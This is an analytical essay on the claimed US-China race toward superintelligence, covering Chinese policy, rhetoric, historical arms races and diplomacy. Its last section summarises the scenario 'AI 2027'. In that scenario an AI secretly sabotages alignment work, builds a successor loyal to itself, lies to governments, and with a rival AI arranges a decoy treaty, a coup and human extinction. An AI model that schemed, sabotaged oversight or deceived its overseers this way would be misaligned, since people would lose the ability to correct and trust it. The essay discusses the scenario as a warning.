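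AI+ is a policy for spreading the use of AI, which a government could want whether or not it believed in superintelligence. It resembles the American policy of promoting AI exports, which people don't generally take as proof of a secret weapons project. Anthropic reasonably treats AI+ as evidence of a contest over adoption and doesn't identify a Chinese state programme to build superintelligence.

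The military evidence is harder to weigh. Anthropic says Chinese strategists hope the "intelligentization" of their forces will let them overtake the American military, and that the army already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate drone swarms and for hacking. CNAS argues that the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and treats AI as an instrument of great-power competition. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, counters that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with few or no military links.

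Both accounts could be largely true, because an army can use a model that a civilian company built for other purposes. The American military, for example, buys commercial AI. If the Chinese military does the same, Amodei has reason to worry about what the Party would do with AI that Chinese companies had already built, but that doesn't mean the Party has ordered anyone to build superintelligence.

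The Chinese government has done or allowed two things that fit badly with a race to build a superweapon. First, Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, and Kimi K3's were due to be released within two weeks of its launch. Giving a model away makes sense for a company trying to win customers from expensive American rivals, but it would be an odd way to treat the early stages of a decisive weapon. Second, Beijing refused imports of some American chips, including Nvidia's H20, which a government in a desperate hurry would probably have taken. McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, or else a sign that officials didn't understand how short of computing power the country was.

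Neither point rules out a secret programme. Beijing could let companies give away their weaker models while hiding a stronger one, and turn down inferior chips while smuggling better ones. But the people who want the United States to race are the ones making the claim, and there is little public evidence of a Chinese superweapon programme.

### Ding's seven objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, criticized Anthropic's 2028 paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the ChinAI newsletter. He compared the company to a church and questioned seven of its assumptions.

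Ding first questions the deadline. Amodei's January 2025 essay set it at 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's new paper is about 2028. Ding says he has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away, and jokes that he looks forward to next year's paper about 2030. This is not quite fair, because Anthropic expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is consistent with it arriving in 2027. Ding's better point is that the date affects the policy. Chip controls may push China to build a chip industry that future controls can't affect, and this matters much more if AI takes ten years or more to change national power.

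Ding then disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy new military capabilities "in weeks, not years." His research on more than ten earlier technologies found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding sees similar obstacles in an OpenAI experiment where three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a while had to spend every Friday cleaning up "AI slop".

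A reader replied that Ding doesn't take seriously the possibility of AI improving itself very quickly. Ding does mention it, but he can't learn much about it from history. His argument also works better for factories and infantry than for hacking, where a few specialists could use a new model on the day they got it.

Anthropic's third assumption is that if Chinese models were nearly as good as American ones, China would put them to better use. Ding has studied this for years and thinks the opposite. Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing, and he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. This is probably his most damaging objection, because Anthropic's bad scenario depends on China adopting AI faster.

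Ding also denies that the world must choose between democratic and authoritarian AI. He worries about Chinese surveillance but compares the fear that Chinese AI will spread dictatorship to the old hope that the internet would spread democracy. The American and Chinese AI industries are also not separate. For example, Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company.

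Ding partly concedes that the Party would have got first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model that finds and exploits software flaws. Chinese rules require companies to report some vulnerabilities to the government, but it is unclear whom the rules cover, and Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. On distillation, he warns that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American developers, and says that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, is a poor spokesman for the cause. Both points may be right, but they don't show how much Chinese labs rely on distillation.

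Finally, Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites *Racing to the Precipice*, which finds that adding teams sometimes reduces the danger. But that result is about the number of teams, and the same paper finds that a bigger lead can allow more safety, which supports Anthropic more than Ding suggests. He makes a stronger argument that tighter chip controls will make it harder to get China's cooperation on safety.

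These objections mostly concern how quickly an advantage in AI would turn into power, and how much China would gain by catching up. None is about whether the Chinese state wants superintelligence. In 2023, Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao argued that Americans overstated China's AI capabilities. Chinese models have since come within months of the frontier, so that argument is now stronger for China's use of AI than for its models.

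### What Chinese officials and experts say about losing control

If Chinese leaders thought that superintelligence might escape everybody's control, they would have a selfish reason not to build it. Some people close to them do think so. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about loss of control from AI that improves itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Politburo members therefore had access to someone who held this view, though his warning doesn't show what he told them.

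The concern also appears in sources closer to the state. According to AI Safety in China, experts warned of risks to "even human survival" in a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. The chairman of a group that writes national AI standards, and has a vice-chair from a police research institute, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

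AI Safety in China reported that he also wanted countries to recognise one another's test results. It also reported that by September 2026 China's AI regulator had itself flagged the risk of losing control.

Concordia AI, which publishes that newsletter, works on AI safety, so it naturally collects signs of concern. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written by visitors to the July 2026 conference, is less encouraging. It reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter, and that the authorities still care mainly about information security and politically sensitive content. Planned standards for AI agents likewise deal mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

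Anthropic says that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The text of Anthropic's paper doesn't name a source for the count. The count covers only published results, so labs may have run tests they didn't publish. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and found serious risks, but made most of the results anonymous.

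Chinese models seem to have weaker safeguards. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. American companies publish more about safety, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says their safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. The institute campaigns against the race, so it has no reason to favor either side.

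### A race that starts later

Supporters of racing can accept all this and reply that Beijing doesn't yet understand the stakes. The Cairo Review essay says Chinese officials know the theory that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage, but have probably not thought it through. It warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where Nvidia's chips are made, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun."

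This is a serious reply, since governments do change course when they are frightened. But it needs evidence of its own, or it would justify racing against any country that might one day decide to race. Good evidence would include:

- the government merging the leading labs or giving them orders about what to train
- most of the country's best chips going to one project
- the leading labs suddenly ceasing to publish models and research
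- restrictions on travel by top researchers, and military-grade security at their labs
- internal documents or speeches in which leaders describe superintelligence as a decisive weapon.

Two developments in 2026 might be early signs that China is racing to build AGI. Anthropic says Chinese labs seem to be keeping more of their best models private, though companies also do this to make money. In October, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported new Chinese export controls on AI, but its analysts did not think the controls would end open-weight releases.

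A demonstration that convinced China's leaders that superintelligence could win a war might also make them fear that it could escape human control, especially if the AI did something nobody had asked for. It is uncertain which lesson they would draw, and the experts who brief them could influence their conclusion.

The chip figures suggest that the United States could safely wait for better evidence. If Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, a Chinese crash programme would start far behind, and satellites would probably detect the construction. The main exception is theft, because a government that stole the weights of an advanced American model could skip much of the work, and large sales of American chips would give it the hardware to run the model. The possibility that China will start late is therefore a good reason to guard the weights and monitor data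 centres, but a weaker reason to try to build superintelligence first.

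## Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

China does not seem to be running a crash programme for superintelligence, but American talk of a race could give it a reason to start one. If a prominent American says that the US must build superintelligence first because the winner will dominate everybody else, Chinese officials could hear a plan to dominate them, spend more on AI and make the work more secret. Americans who had warned of a race would then feel vindicated and call for the US to move faster, which Chinese officials would notice in turn. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, because each country's attempts to feel safer make the other feel less safe.

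A hypothetical example shows how talk alone could start a race. Suppose each country adds half a unit of effort for every unit it believes the other has added. An American speech adds no effort, but Chinese officials mistake it for one unit and add half a unit. The Americans respond with a quarter, China with an eighth, and so on. In the end China has added two-thirds of a unit and America a third, although neither had planned to add anything. If each country responds with 0.9 units instead of half a unit, the totals are about 4.7 and 4.3. If China ignores speeches, neither country adds anything. The harm therefore depends on how strongly each government reacts, which can only be determined from evidence.

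If China does react, race talk creates its own justification, because it makes China likelier to carry on if America stopped.

Talk of a race could also do harm even if China does not react to it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that military competition in AI is an arms race, but warns that countries that believe they are in one may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. American companies can also cite the race when they ask their government not to regulate them.

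### A dangerous fiction

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of a race as a hazard distinct from an actual race. They worried that both could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety, and they looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. They thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

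Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since taken a harder line. In a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, he calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which one of his co-authors wrote. He thinks the story distorts reality and might also be self-fulfilling. The reasoning, given in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the story, and the companies actually racing to AGI are mostly American.

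Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China that the winner-takes-all story is already damaging cooperation. They noted that the international network of AI safety institutes had left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. But governments made both decisions, and could have done so for ordinary reasons of security or trade.

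Americans have been talking about an AI race with China since 2017. If the race is still largely a fiction, nearly a decade of talk has not made it real. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer reads as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed itself to any particular approach. Talk could still help to cause a race, since the models are now much more powerful and the talk has become more extreme, but for now this is a warning about what China might do. Essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) and Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* also describe the race story as self-fulfilling, and they too would need evidence that Beijing has changed course because of it.

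### The German bomb and the missile gap

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two earlier races in which the other side was barely competing.

Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and other scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and he needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans went ahead, and by 1944 they were spending 0.4% of their national income on the project. Belfield and Ruhl think the project led to nuclear weapons sooner, and that without it the Soviet Union could not have stolen its secrets and built its own bomb so quickly.

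This precedent shows that frightened scientists can speed up work on a weapon that their enemy isn't building. It isn't evidence that talk provokes a rival, because the scientists lobbied in private and Germany never responded. Belfield and Ruhl also concede that the scientists were "surely right" to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. Their decision to continue later is harder to defend. By late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned that there was no German bomb to deter, and he resigned, but his colleagues stayed.

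AI insiders know far more about China than Szilard knew about Germany. They can use Chinese models, read Chinese papers and estimate how many chips Huawei makes, so they would have less excuse for being wrong. Rotblat's experience suggests that a national AGI project founded to beat China would probably continue even if it became clear that China wasn't racing.

In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. They called for a crash programme, and the United States began one. In 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Officials had sidelined Army and Navy analysts who doubted the gap, and they kept the true figures secret for years.

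The missile gap is better evidence for the spiral, because talk helped to create it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. He was bluffing, but the Americans built a huge missile force, and the Soviet Union later built one to match. An American who announces that his country is about to gain permanent dominance through AI likewise gives his rival a reason to be afraid, whether or not the boast is true.

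The comparison has limits. The experts of 1958 were wrong about what the Soviet Union had, whereas Chinese AI companies really are within months of the American frontier, and the doubt is about what Beijing intends. This doubt may also last longer than the one about Soviet missiles. Satellites could eventually photograph missile sites, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can easily count AI capabilities. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who thinks countries could fake advances in AI fairly easily and trick their rivals into chasing something unachievable.

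Belfield and Ruhl also picked two cases in which the fear turned out to be mistaken, but other fears were justified. The first Soviet atomic bomb came years earlier than American officials expected, and the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb when President Truman ordered one. Belfield and Ruhl accept that some sprints are right. Their article grew out of Ruhl's criticism of Belfield's earlier essay on Szilard and the missile-gap analyst Daniel Ellsberg, according to Ruhl's forum post about the article, *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*.

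Another Cold War case complicates the case against race talk. President Nixon announced the end of America's biological weapons programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were continuing it in secret and went on to build the largest such programme in history. Quieter American rhetoric about AI might likewise not reassure Chinese leaders much unless they could check what American labs were doing.

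### What came before June 2024

If the insiders' essays started the race, the talk and the policies should come after them. Most came before. Transformer gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | China's State Council sets the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| 2017 | Sam Altman tells American intelligence officials that China has launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needs billions in government money, as the New Yorker later reports |
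| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg warns the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, calls for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips |

In 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wrote in *US-China AI Race* that race rhetoric had gone from a sporadic talking point to an "increasingly institutionalized position". Aschenbrenner and Amodei were adding to a seven-year-old conversation that began partly because China had published an ambitious plan.

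The dates do more to rule out the essays as a cause than to rule out the AI safety community. Altman was helping to run a lab founded in the name of safety when he made his pitch in 2017, and one of the officials who looked into it concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch." People who worried about AGI also contributed to the chip controls. Transformer, citing Wired, traces the key work on them to a small group that included Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published *Racing to the Precipice*.

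Transformer also says that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder, so the publication had no obvious motive to exaggerate the connection.

According to an essay in The Cairo Review, the concern in 2021 and 2022 was that anybody might misuse advanced AI. It later became a concern that China, as an authoritarian state, might reach AGI first. Policymakers then wanted both to help American companies build AGI and to slow China down. If this account is right, people worried about AI safety helped turn a general fear into a national contest, though mostly inside government and think tanks, and before the famous essays appeared.

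### Who in Washington used the essays

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. This is the most quoted example of the insiders' supposed influence. Given the timing and wording, the commission may have read the essay, but it could also have taken the Manhattan Project comparison from elsewhere, since Altman had used it with intelligence officials seven years earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write only that the essay has "reportedly been influential in US policy circles," which is plausible but doesn't show that a particular recommendation came from it.

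In Amodei's case, it is harder to say who persuaded whom. According to Transformer, he credited the entente strategy to a draft from RAND, a think tank that has advised the American government for decades. If so, the idea passed from Washington policy circles to Amodei and back to them under his name. Chhabra himself moved from a think tank to the White House and then to Anthropic, where he now lobbies for tighter versions of the controls he had worked on.

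There is better evidence that policymakers adopted ideas that both the insiders and others held. Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. In January 2025, Axios journalists wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's most senior advisers "came back to China". Officials may have learned these three ideas from the essays, the think tanks or private conversations with the labs.

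The insiders' influence then seems to have shrunk. The Trump administration kept the race framing but dropped much of the theory behind it. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title, but Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, so he favoured selling chips to China, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei recommended.

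### Who else was saying it

Washington would have heard about the race without help from people worried about safety. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, had argued that either America would own AI or its adversaries would. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. His firm also paid for a website, where it told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." An advocacy group funded by Meta ran television ads about the race. OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count.

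Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

American policy would probably have been only slightly different without the insiders' essays, because so many rich and well-connected people were saying the same thing. Contractors would still have wanted contracts, and companies fewer rules. David Sacks used DeepSeek's R1 model to defend Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, saying it showed that the race "was very competitive". He could have made that argument without Aschenbrenner's writing.

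But the insiders did add a claim that Karp and Zuckerberg had not made. The older message was that America should stay ahead in an important technology, as it might in aircraft or semiconductors. Aschenbrenner claimed that whoever is a few months ahead at the right moment may rule the world. This claim leaves much less room for compromise, and would frighten a foreign government more if that government believed it. It is also more persuasive from someone known for worrying about AI than from someone selling software to the army. So the insiders probably deserve little blame for the rivalry, but more for the belief that it will have a final winner.

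Essays and advertisements matter mainly because of the policies they support, and China has reacted more clearly to those policies than to the messages themselves. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's "escalatory response" as a snowball effect, in which a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, finds that Chinese policymakers have reason to push harder to make all their own chips. Even if no Chinese official ever read their essays, the insiders who campaigned for export controls share responsibility for that reaction.

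A country that makes its own chips isn't necessarily racing to AGI, and China's chip programmes began before the export controls. Supporters of the controls can also reasonably accept that the controls have provoked China and still think limiting its computing power is worth it.

Even without any hostility, one country's progress can speed up the other's. An article in Lawfare argues that knowledge is "leaky", so when the leader in AI accelerates, competitors often catch up faster. If so, American companies may be helping China advance by building better models, and would do so whether or not anyone called the contest a race.

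### How Washington and Beijing answered Amodei

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to slow down. This was a good test of whether softer language from an insider would get a softer response, but it was flawed because Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment.

Trump responded by insisting that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." The New York Times reported the remarks two days later, and Rendall and colleagues quote them.

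Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had rejected a pause even more directly: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) dates this remark to 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, though people sometimes take it as a reply to him. Bessent gave no evidence that China would refuse. He used the insiders' familiar argument that stopping alone is pointless to reject a pause in general.

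China's commerce ministry also criticized Amodei's essay, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) quotes this remark from the Global Times, a state newspaper. Stan's headline, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, gives the impression that the Chinese government used the phrase "Cold War", but the quoted remark does not contain it.

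This is the closest thing in the public record to the misreading that starts the spiral. A company's chief executive posted his opinions on his own website, and a Chinese ministry took them as proof of what the American government wanted. The ministry may have known he wasn't speaking for the government and seen a chance to complain about the chip controls. But Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, gave the Global Times a reason why Chinese readers might treat a company's views as its government's. He said an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. Amodei has described AI that way for years.

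The Chinese critics objected mostly to the chip policy. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead. China Daily, an official newspaper, called the plan an attempt to "blunt China's AI advance" and compared it to a club that writes its rules before deciding whom to invite (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). Beijing would probably object in much the same way if insiders stopped using the word "race" but kept asking for the same controls.

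China Daily argued that treating AI as a zero-sum contest makes the risks harder to manage, and that China and America should cooperate where neither can deal with the consequences alone. It did not conclude that China should race harder. This is weak evidence about Chinese policy, because state media have an incentive to sound reasonable when criticising America. But if the government wanted to prepare its public for a desperate race, it would presumably have newspapers argue for one.

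### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials were arranging to talk even as they blamed each other. Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in May 2026, and Bessent was due to lead the American side in a dialogue on AI that September, although one report said it would not take place. The Center for American Progress cites a Reuters report that the Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that AI labs in both countries "police themselves".

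China's state broadcaster set out two principles for the talks, and many observers took them to be Beijing's conditions. It said the governments should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and that any American rules should apply equally to American companies. It singled out Anthropic, a safety-focused lab, as a company that Washington should investigate before asking China to restrict its own models. Anthropic's years of campaigning against Chinese AI had made it a convenient target, which is a minor drawback of its rhetoric.

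Race talk has also made it harder for people in China to argue for caution. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published the AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote about a government document, but it suggests that American race talk could plausibly weaken the people in China most likely to support a joint slowdown.

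The talks nevertheless produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the United States announced on 25 September after Trump and Xi met again, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). As of early October, the next exchange is due by November.

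An incident channel resembles the first of five steps that the Center for American Progress had recommended. The think tank also wanted the governments to define what counts as a genuine security threat, start a working group on pacing, share research on controlling AI, and issue a joint statement about losing control of it. A channel lets governments warn each other, but it doesn't slow AI development.

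Each side's fear can make the other go faster, but fear can also make governments negotiate. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party is probably less afraid of its own labs than of an American company that rushes out an uncontrollable model under pressure from competitors and investors. A Chinese leader who believed that might respond to American race talk by asking for inspections, because speeding up China's own work would not make American labs safer.

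The American government has also shown more restraint than its slogans suggest. The same think tank reports that the Trump administration created a secret system that in effect licenses frontier models, took two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It largely exempted Chinese open-weight models, so for a time the government restricted American companies more than their Chinese competitors. This is hard to reconcile with the view that talk of a race forces a government to abandon all restraint.

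## Race scenarios by former lab staff: warning or normalization

Former lab staff have also written about the race with China as a story. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how an American and a Chinese company might reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI a year earlier, Larsen had done safety research at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, and Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and received feedback from more than 100 people.

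A story like this can warn officials about where a race leads. It can also normalize the race by making it seem the natural setting for every decision about AI, even though Kokotajlo and his co-authors clearly dread the race they describe.

### What the race does in the plot

*AI 2027* gives its American company an invented name, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real firm. A note explains that OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, stands for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can do AI research because it wants to win "twin arms races" against China and its American competitors.

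In the scenario, the Chinese government joins the race in mid-2026. The General Secretary has always distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Party persuade him that he can't ignore AGI any longer. He starts to nationalize AI research and builds a secure site for DeepCent beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China then has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind.

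In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2. They use an insider's credentials to copy them in fragments from about 25 servers in less than two hours. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

After the theft, the rivalry with China keeps defeating proposals for caution:

| Date in the story | What happens | What the race does |
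|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | The Pentagon requires security clearances at OpenBrain | The company sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers |
| August 2027 | American diplomats consider an arms control treaty | Officials prefer to widen America's lead, and Chinese overtures get nowhere |
| September 2027 | The safety team wants to shelve a suspicious model, Agent-4 | Managers hesitate because DeepCent is two months behind |
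| November 2027, race ending | China offers big concessions in return for a pause | The president refuses because America is winning |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | The two countries discuss a joint pause | Neither wants to look as if it is giving in |
| April 2028, slowdown ending | Some people beg for more time to check a superintelligent model | OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind |

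In September, the American leaders think their lead is too small to risk. In the scenario's race ending, their lead has grown to three months by November, and they see no reason to give it up.

Short gaps seem enormous in the scenario because research moves so fast. By September 2027, algorithmic progress with Agent-4 is about 50 times faster than it would be without AI. If OpenBrain paused for two months, it would lose about eight years of progress at the old rate. Someone who doubts that AI research could speed up this much has little reason to share the characters' fear of losing two months.

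Part of AI 2027 has matched events. It puts Chinese models about six months behind American ones, which is within the range of real estimates for 2026. But there is no public sign that Beijing has nationalized AI research or sent most of its new chips to one site. The plot depends heavily on that decision, which turns a commercial race into a state's race for a superweapon. Beijing could still make it later. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

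### Two endings and one vote

An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to sabotage them. OpenBrain's alignment researchers write a memo about this and other warning signs, and someone leaks it to the New York Times. The government then sets up a committee of officials and company managers to decide whether to keep using the model. *AI 2027* notes in a summary that the people making this decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

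In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins the American government's trust. It tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace treaty that their AI systems have negotiated for the systems' own benefit, and agree to replace both systems with a joint one. In 2030 the joint system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. This is a suicide race in Tegmark's sense, since neither government gains anything from racing.

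In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. They replace it with one whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain has lost its lead by December.

In *AI 2027*, the president then restores the lead by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's. China asks for a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one. The diplomats decide to do nothing, and in February 2028 the president chooses a strategy labelled "We win, they lose" from a list drawn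 up by his AI adviser.

Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, so humanity survives because of a delay of only about four months. AI 2027 admits that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic. Researchers have a properly aligned model by January, three months after the vote, with AI doing most of the work.

The deal with China is also odd. China's AI, which is secretly misaligned, offers to betray the Chinese government to the American AI in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a decoy treaty for the public and design a new AI to enforce the real one. In 2030, a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years overthrows the Communist Party. Countries then join a world government "under United Nations branding but obvious U.S. control."

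Even the happy ending requires America to have far more computing power than China, and China's leaders to lose everything in a treaty they think is fair. A Chinese official would find little reason in it to cooperate. The ending is closer to Amodei's "eternal 1991" than to anything halt advocates have proposed.

AI 2027 does not recommend its slowdown ending. It says that slowing was a better choice than racing, but does not endorse many of the other decisions in either ending. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and invites them to publish their own scenarios.

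### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a warning from normalization:

- Does the text show the race as a choice or as fate?
- How does the race end?
- Could an agreement stop it?
- What did readers in power take from it?

*AI 2027* makes loss of control depend on a committee vote, whose outcome two members could have reversed by changing their votes. It presents the race with China as much harder to avoid, because the race begins before the vote and continues after it in both endings. A reader could reasonably conclude that America should handle its AI more carefully while still trying to beat China.

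The race ending is a clear warning. The slowdown ending weakens that warning, because America pauses briefly, overtakes China again and ends up in charge of the world. Someone who reads both may conclude that the answer is to keep racing but do better alignment research.

The scenario handles the possibility of an agreement much better. It describes ways to check compliance, such as having each country register its best chips with the other and fit them with tamper-resistant monitors. Each side would assume the other had hidden some data centres, but small secret ones couldn't keep up with the large, inspected ones. In the scenario, the main obstacle is political. China seeks arms control in August 2027, joins calls for a pause in October, and asks for a slowdown in each ending. American leaders refuse or let the talks fail every time. This nearly reverses the usual argument that America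 can't stop because China wouldn't.

Aschenbrenner's essay and Anthropic's paper about 2028 give different answers:

| | *AI 2027* | Aschenbrenner | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice or fate? | One vote decides whether people keep control, but the race goes on | The national project is inevitable | America can choose a longer lead, but the contest continues |
| How does it end? | Extinction, or a world government under American control | A settlement on American terms, if America has a big enough lead | A long American lead, or a close contest with China |
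| Could an agreement stop it? | Yes, but American leaders refuse | Not until America is clearly winning | It supports safety talks but proposes no halt |
| What did readers in power take from it? | Vance worried that China wouldn't pause | A commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, perhaps independently | No clear evidence |

By these tests, *AI 2027* is more of a warning than the other two. It is the only one that depicts a race ending in extinction, and the only one in which China wants to stop. Anthropic published its two scenarios a year after Kokotajlo and his co-authors asked for something similar, but nobody loses control of an AI in either of them.

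### What the vice-president took from it

In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025, Vance discussed AI with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had just interviewed Kokotajlo on Interesting Times. Douthat had introduced Kokotajlo by talking about Skynet and "some kind of machine god", without mentioning China.

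When Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

Vance's answer is discouraging for anyone who hoped the story would persuade officials to stop. He gave the same reason for not pausing that OpenBrain's managers give shortly before they lose control of their AI. He also didn't mention the offers of a pause that China makes in the story.

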